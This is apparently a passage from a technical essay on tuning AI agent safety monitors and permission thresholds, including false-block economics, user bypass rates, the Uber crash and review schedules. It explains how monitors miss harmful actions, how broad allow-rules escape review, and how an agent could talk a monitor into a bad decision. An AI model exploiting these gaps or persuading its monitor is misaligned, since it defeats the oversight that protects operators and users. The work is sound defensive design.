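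The prompt should describe in plain words what the action will do. If a command identifies a storage volume only by its ID number, the user can't judge the effect of approving it. A more useful prompt would be "Delete the customer database. It holds 18,000 records, a program used it four minutes ago, and there is no backup." None of the studies above tested this wording on people who supervise agents, but Caper's report of what a command had changed greatly improved a monitor's decisions, and the same information would probably help a person.

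Those facts should come from checks on the system, not from the agent's account. An agent that has mistaken a live database for an unused copy will describe it as one. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's monitor so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and a human reviewer needs the same protection.

The timing of a prompt also affects how people respond to it. Doctors interviewed about alert fatigue said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A permission prompt in the middle of a task has the same disadvantage. Since users reject 39% of plans, the plan may be a better place to list any irreversible step. The agent should still ask again if the target differs from the one in the plan, but not if the user has already approved that exact action on that exact target.

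Prompts for irreversible actions should also look different from the others and perhaps take longer to approve. For example, requiring the user to type the name of the database would at least make them read it. Operators should reserve such obstacles for the few actions that justify them, since a similar one delayed treatment in the hospital warfarin trial.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves for the most consequential changes to live systems. The safety benefit depends on how carefully they do it. An operator could measure this by occasionally showing reviewers a realistic harmful action that can't run, recording their response, and then telling them straight away that it was a test. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and telling the screener afterwards.

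Suppose reviewers refuse 12 of 40 such prompts about configuration changes. The catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%, so the true rate could be above or below the 20% minimum for asking at $1 a question. If more tests put it below the minimum, the monitor should block those changes without asking.

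## How thresholds loosen over time and what holds them

A block threshold is only one of the settings that determine what an agent can do. Users can also tell the monitor to trust more destinations, turn the checks off, or write allow-rules that let certain commands run without review. People usually make these changes one at a time, after a block has annoyed them. Each change may be reasonable, but after a year the company may be taking risks that nobody would have accepted all at once.

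### Why complaints push thresholds one way

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor has auto mode's published error rates. It makes about 40 false blocks and 1.7 false allows a week. Users notice every false block immediately. If someone eventually traces one in five false allows back to the monitor, the operator learns of roughly one false allow every three weeks, while users notice about 120 false blocks in the same period.

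An operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will nearly always loosen it. The change seems to work because complaints fall the same day, while the extra harm may take months to appear.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) points out that developers often tune thresholds on acceptance rates and user feedback, which measure what users will tolerate rather than what they meant. It also calls false allows the visible failure and says that asking too many questions looks safer on paper. A false allow is visible when it deletes a database, which everyone notices within minutes, but nobody may ever notice one that puts a confidential file in the wrong storage folder. Between disasters, the operator hears only about blocked actions.

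In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The study concludes that repeatedly clicking "allow" isn't enough evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

Some products add to the imbalance. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code offers to draft a description of the user's environment if the user hasn't written one and auto mode has blocked several actions. It bases the draft partly on commands the agent ran in recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards it as a whole. This probably prevents many false blocks. But Claude Code can't make a similar offer after a false allow, because it can't detect one.

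### What users do to the settings

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. (The shell is the program that carries out typed commands.) The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

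Many of the rules were extremely broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can also delete files or send data. Almost everyone who wrote a rule therefore allowed nearly everything if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of only the users who wrote rules.

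The upward trend doesn't prove that people were becoming less patient, because a rule stays in force until someone deletes it. The share of users with a rule would tend to rise even if people wrote new rules at a steady pace. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with auto mode.

OpenAI saw similar behaviour in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, where the sandbox enforces no limits, wrote overly broad rules, or approved commands without understanding them. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". These users work at an AI company and presumably know what Python can do, so they more likely did this for convenience than out of ignorance.

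The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience. Some of the increase may reflect trust the agent has earned.

A stricter monitor can reduce the share of harmful actions caught if people bypass it more often. If a monitor catches 83% of the harmful actions it screens, but people bypass it in a quarter of sessions, the system catches about 62% of all harmful actions, assuming harm is equally common in all sessions. A stricter monitor might catch 95% of the harmful actions it screens, but if it annoyed people so much that they bypassed it in 40% of sessions, the system would catch only 57%.

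It is harder to say how much damage this causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. That is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off, but the two figures come from different sources, so comparing them doesn't establish whether automatic approval makes damage more likely.

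### How more work loosens a threshold

A monitor can also become more lenient because the agent is doing more work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a week and its users will put up with 100 false blocks. The operator sets the threshold to give a false-block rate of 1%. If the monitor's discriminability, d′, is 3, its catch rate follows from the earlier formula:

z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 3 − 2.33 = 0.67

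This gives a catch rate, H, of about 75%. The company then gives the agent ten times as much work, but users will still accept only 100 false blocks. The false-block rate, F, therefore has to fall from 1% to 0.1%, for which z(F) is −3.09. This lowers z(H) to −0.09 and the catch rate to 46%.

The table shows the steps in between, assuming that about 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful.

| Harmless actions a week | False-block rate | Catch rate | Harmful actions missed a week | Block threshold |
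|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 75% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 66% | 6.7 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 55% | 23 | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 46% | 54 | 10.6% |

The agent does ten times as much work, but the monitor misses 21 times as many harmful actions. A threshold of 1.2% implies that a false allow is about 84 times as bad as a false block, while 10.6% implies that it is only about 8.5 times as bad, even though nobody decided that harmful actions had become less serious.

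Growth on this scale is plausible. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer she interviewed at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once.

The rule for calculating a threshold from costs, B / (A + B), doesn't include the number of actions. If the costs haven't changed, the threshold should stay the same and false blocks should increase with the number of actions, to 1,000 a week in this example. That may be tolerable if the agent recovers from most of them without help. Otherwise the monitor has to improve. It would need a d′ of about 3.8 to keep a catch rate of 75% with a false-block rate of 0.1%.

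When action classes share one budget for false blocks, growth in one class can loosen the thresholds for the others. If the extra work is all file edits, those edits still use up more of the same 100 false blocks, so the threshold for deletions loosens too. The operator can prevent this by keeping irreversible classes out of the shared budget and setting their thresholds by the harm that mistakes in them would cause.

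### Uber's test vehicle

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how a measure against false alarms delayed the car's emergency response.

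The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It didn't alert the operator during that second.

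When the second ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because its designers had allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision entirely. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually, but it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since another driver may run into a car that brakes hard for no reason. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say whether false alarms caused any of these collisions.

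Other protections were missing. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car because the two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test vehicles. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera faced her, but Uber rarely reviewed its recordings.

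The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The delay in braking relied on an alert operator to step in, yet Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked on the first. It had no safety division, and the head of operations was also the safety manager. Whoever runs an AI monitor can make a similar mistake by loosening its threshold on the assumption that users review the agent's work, when they have stopped doing so because they rely on the monitor.

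After the crash, Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45 and had improved the car's detection software. The delay may have prevented some false alarms before those changes. It is unclear whether removing the delay alone would have saved the woman, because 1.2 seconds left very little time to stop.

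### When loosening is justified

A threshold should rise if a false allow becomes less harmful or a false block becomes more harmful. In the earlier example, the reliable backup raised the threshold for production deletions from 0.001% to 0.05%.

A better monitor justifies letting more actions run, usually without a change to the threshold. If it is well calibrated, it scores more harmless actions below the existing threshold, so there are fewer false blocks. It may also be precise enough to replace a fixed rule that blocked a whole class of actions.

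A threshold has eroded if it has moved but the costs and error rates behind it have not changed. Anyone who proposes a looser threshold should have to say which cost or error rate has changed and how they measured it. A record without problems is rarely enough evidence. If 200 production deletions have run without a problem, the true risk could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 1,500 times the threshold of 0.001%.

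Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize, without data, that easy, reliable recovery could tempt developers to weaken their initial checks. Some weakening would be right, since recovery reduces the harm from a mistake. The danger is that recovery later becomes less reliable but the threshold stays the same. If the restore rate for that production backup fell from 99% to 90%, the threshold should drop from 0.05% to 0.009%. Permission for the looser threshold should therefore lapse whenever a restore test fails.

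A vendor can also loosen a monitor's rules in an update. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocked by default. A later version allowed routine pushes to that branch. From version 2.1.211, auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the current project, but it still judges branches with names like "production" individually and blocks pushes that would overwrite history or expose secrets.

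This change makes sense where a push is easy to reverse. But if a company's main branch feeds straight into its live website, a bad push reaches customers before anyone can revert it, so that company should require confirmation for those pushes. Claude Code has a command that prints the built-in rules, so an operator can save the output and compare it with the new output after each update.

### Never-approve rules

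For the most dangerous classes of action, the operator can set a fixed block instead of leaving the decision to the monitor. Claude Code has two ways to do this. A "hard deny" is a written instruction that the monitor applies whatever the user asks for, and by default it covers sending private data outside. A deny rule in the permission system blocks an action before the monitor sees it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that such a rule applies even in the mode that skips other checks.

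A deny rule is firmer than a written instruction to the monitor, because the monitor might misjudge whether an action falls under the instruction. But ordinary code matches the deny rule against tools and commands, so the rule covers only those its author thought of. Telling the agent "don't push until I've reviewed this" is weaker than either, since Claude Code may lose the message when it condenses a long conversation.

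Some companies already combine auto mode with fixed limits. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro ban commands that delete whole folders, and that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live infrastructure. These accounts come from Anthropic's own customer stories and don't measure how much harm the limits prevented, but these are sensible actions to restrict.

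Rigid rules can do damage when they stop a task halfway. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit to reserve an apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. Before making an irreversible payment, an agent should check which later steps a fixed rule might block.

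A fixed rule can also push people into a looser mode. When a hard deny blocks an action in Claude Code, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand to carry it out. Someone who leaves auto mode for one urgent transfer may forget to switch back, so an exception should expire after one action.

### Setting aside broad allow-rules

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, until the user switches to another mode. If it kept applying them, a user who had allowed every command beginning with "python" would have exempted some of the most dangerous commands from review.

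Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. Even a narrow rule can let through a command with an unexpected and destructive option. An operator can close this gap with a setting that sends every shell command to the monitor, but this slows the agent down. If each review takes two seconds, a session with 300 shell commands takes ten minutes longer. That delay may be too long for routine coding but acceptable for an agent that works on live systems. Anthropic hasn't published how much harm either measure prevents.

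### Who can loosen a rule

Anyone should be able to make a monitor stricter in an emergency, but the person who wants an irreversible action to run shouldn't be able to loosen the rule that stops it. The decision to loosen it should belong to someone who is accountable for any losses, such as the owner of the data.

Claude Code's company-wide settings only partly prevent developers from loosening a company's rules. Developers can add rules but can't remove the company's. However, Anthropic warns that a developer's allow rule can override the company's ordinary block rules, called "soft deny" rules. A company that wants a firm limit has to use a hard deny or, better still, a deny rule in the permission system.

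Auto mode's rules can't come from a project's shared settings files, because a downloaded project could then bring its own allow-rules. This is a good precaution, but it means developers keep their rules in files on their own computers, which their colleagues probably never see. The company should collect these rules centrally if it wants to know how strict its monitor is.

Separate approval takes time. If an answer usually takes two days, developers will look for a way around the process, so approval should cover only the few classes of action where a mistake would do serious harm. A developer who wants a looser rule for scratch files shouldn't have to ask anyone.

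### Reasons and expiry dates

Permissions often outlast the circumstances that justified them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, describes access that remained available after conditions had changed, without anyone renewing or narrowing it. For example, a developer might let an agent write to a storage folder during a week-long migration, and the agent might still have that access a year later, when the folder holds customer records.

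Few teams seem to revisit their agents' settings. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found that 74% had two or fewer recorded changes. Only 31 files, or 0.5%, stated explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the files that control automated software builds. Some of the agent files may have been new or already correct, and teams may set permissions elsewhere. Still, a company that relied on such files would have little record of who granted which permissions, or why.

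Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The record of a threshold change should also include the old and new values and the measurement that justified the change. Suppose a team makes two exceptions a month. If none expire, it has 48 in force after two years. If each expires after 90 days and none are renewed, it has about six.

Neither study tested whether expiry dates reduce harm, and renewals could become another prompt that people approve without reading. To avoid this, the system can let unused exceptions lapse, request renewal only for those the agent used in the past month, and show what the agent did with each one.

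### Planted test actions

An operator can't tell from ordinary traffic that a monitor has started missing more harmful actions, because nobody sees most of the misses. Planted tests solve this by adding actions already known to be harmful. Airport X-ray systems, for example, insert fake weapons into the images of about 1% to 4% of bags.

The operator can test the monitor itself by replaying a hidden set of harmful actions after every change of settings, without executing any of them. This takes only computing time and the effort of keeping the set realistic. To test human reviewers, the operator has to mix test cases in with real prompts, so collecting enough results takes longer.

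Scoring individual reviewers takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time and using a large set of threats that is representative of real ones. It also recommends adjusting for each image's difficulty. Otherwise, a reviewer who happened to get the five easiest tests would look better than a more careful colleague.

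If the catch rate falls from 75% to 46%, an operator needs about 40 planted actions before the change and 40 after it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A smaller fall, from 75% to 65%, would take about 325 before and 325 after. An operator can easily replay that many through a monitor, but a reviewer who answers 50 prompts a week, 2% of them planted, would take 40 weeks to see 40 planted actions. A team of ten could do it in four weeks if the operator pooled their results.

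Tests also take up reviewers' time, and a reviewer who expects them may mistake a real emergency for another test. Giving feedback right after each test helps, because a reviewer who hears nothing then knows that the action was real.

### Catch rates for each class

An overall catch rate can improve while the monitor gets worse at stopping the most damaging actions. Suppose a test set contains 180 data leaks and 20 deletions. The monitor catches 162 leaks and 18 deletions, or 90% of each. After an update, it catches 171 leaks but only 12 deletions. The overall catch rate rises from 90% to 91.5%, while the rate for deletions falls to 60%.

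Operators usually have far more current information about friction than about missed harm. Trębacz and colleagues list the measures OpenAI tracks in production, including approval rates, delays, user overrides and frequently flagged commands. Their safety figures come mainly from artificial cases, so they go out of date unless someone reruns the tests. An operator should show the latest catch rate for each class, with its date, next to the daily false-block figures.

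The number of blocks doesn't measure the catch rate. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode has a real effect. The figure shows that the monitor is active, but not how many of the denials were right. If it fell to 5%, the agent might have become safer, the monitor might have become more accurate, or the monitor might have started allowing more harmful actions.

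### More context before a stricter threshold

Making a monitor stricter after it misses a harmful action adds false blocks, and complaints about them may soon push the threshold back up. Better information avoids this problem by reducing both missed harms and false blocks, as Caper's reports did.

Suppose the monitor with a d′ of 3 catches 46% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Raising the catch rate to 66% by tightening the threshold alone would produce five times as many false blocks. If better information raised d′ to 3.5, the monitor would catch 66% with no extra false blocks.

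Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the monitor lacks context. By default, auto mode trusts only the current working folder and the places where that project's code is stored, so it may block a push to another of the company's repositories. Listing the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services fixes the most common false blocks. Listing the systems that hold sensitive data can make the monitor stricter about them, because auto mode otherwise relies on clues such as "prod" in a system's name to identify them.

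Anthropic also gave the monitor the project's current Git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work. These commands are harmless unless there is uncommitted work, so without the Git status, no threshold could have handled both cases correctly.

The monitor's context needs upkeep because a storage folder on the trusted list may later become public, and the monitor will go on treating it as safe. Each entry should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, like any other exception. If the user wants to allow only one blocked action, asking the agent for that exact action is safer than adding a permanent entry.

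### A review schedule

The intervals and triggers below are a reasonable starting point for a company whose agents take thousands of actions a week. They are judgments, not findings from a study.

| When | What to check | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | New allow-rules, trusted destinations and overrides | A new rule covers an irreversible class | Suspend it until the data's owner approves it |
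| Every month | Number of actions and share of sessions with checks off | Volume has doubled, or the bypass share has risen by five points | Recalculate the false-block budget and fix the commonest false block |
| Every quarter | Planted tests for each class, restore tests and expired exceptions | The catch rate has clearly fallen, or a restore fails | Return to the last settings that passed, or use a fixed rule |
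| After any update to the agent, its tools or the monitor | The hidden test set and the built-in rules | Error rates or default rules have changed | Delay the update for irreversible classes |
| After a harmful action or near miss | The score, and any rule or mode that let the action run | The action never reached the monitor | Close that route before changing the threshold |

When the catch rate appears to have fallen, the operator should respond fastest where mistakes can't be undone. For production deletions, the operator should block them all first and investigate afterwards. At $5 per false block, blocking a week's 20 harmless deletions costs $100, while one wrong deletion costs $500,000. For version-controlled edits, the operator should investigate before blocking, because blocking 9,000 harmless edits would cost $45,000 and a bad edit costs only $15.
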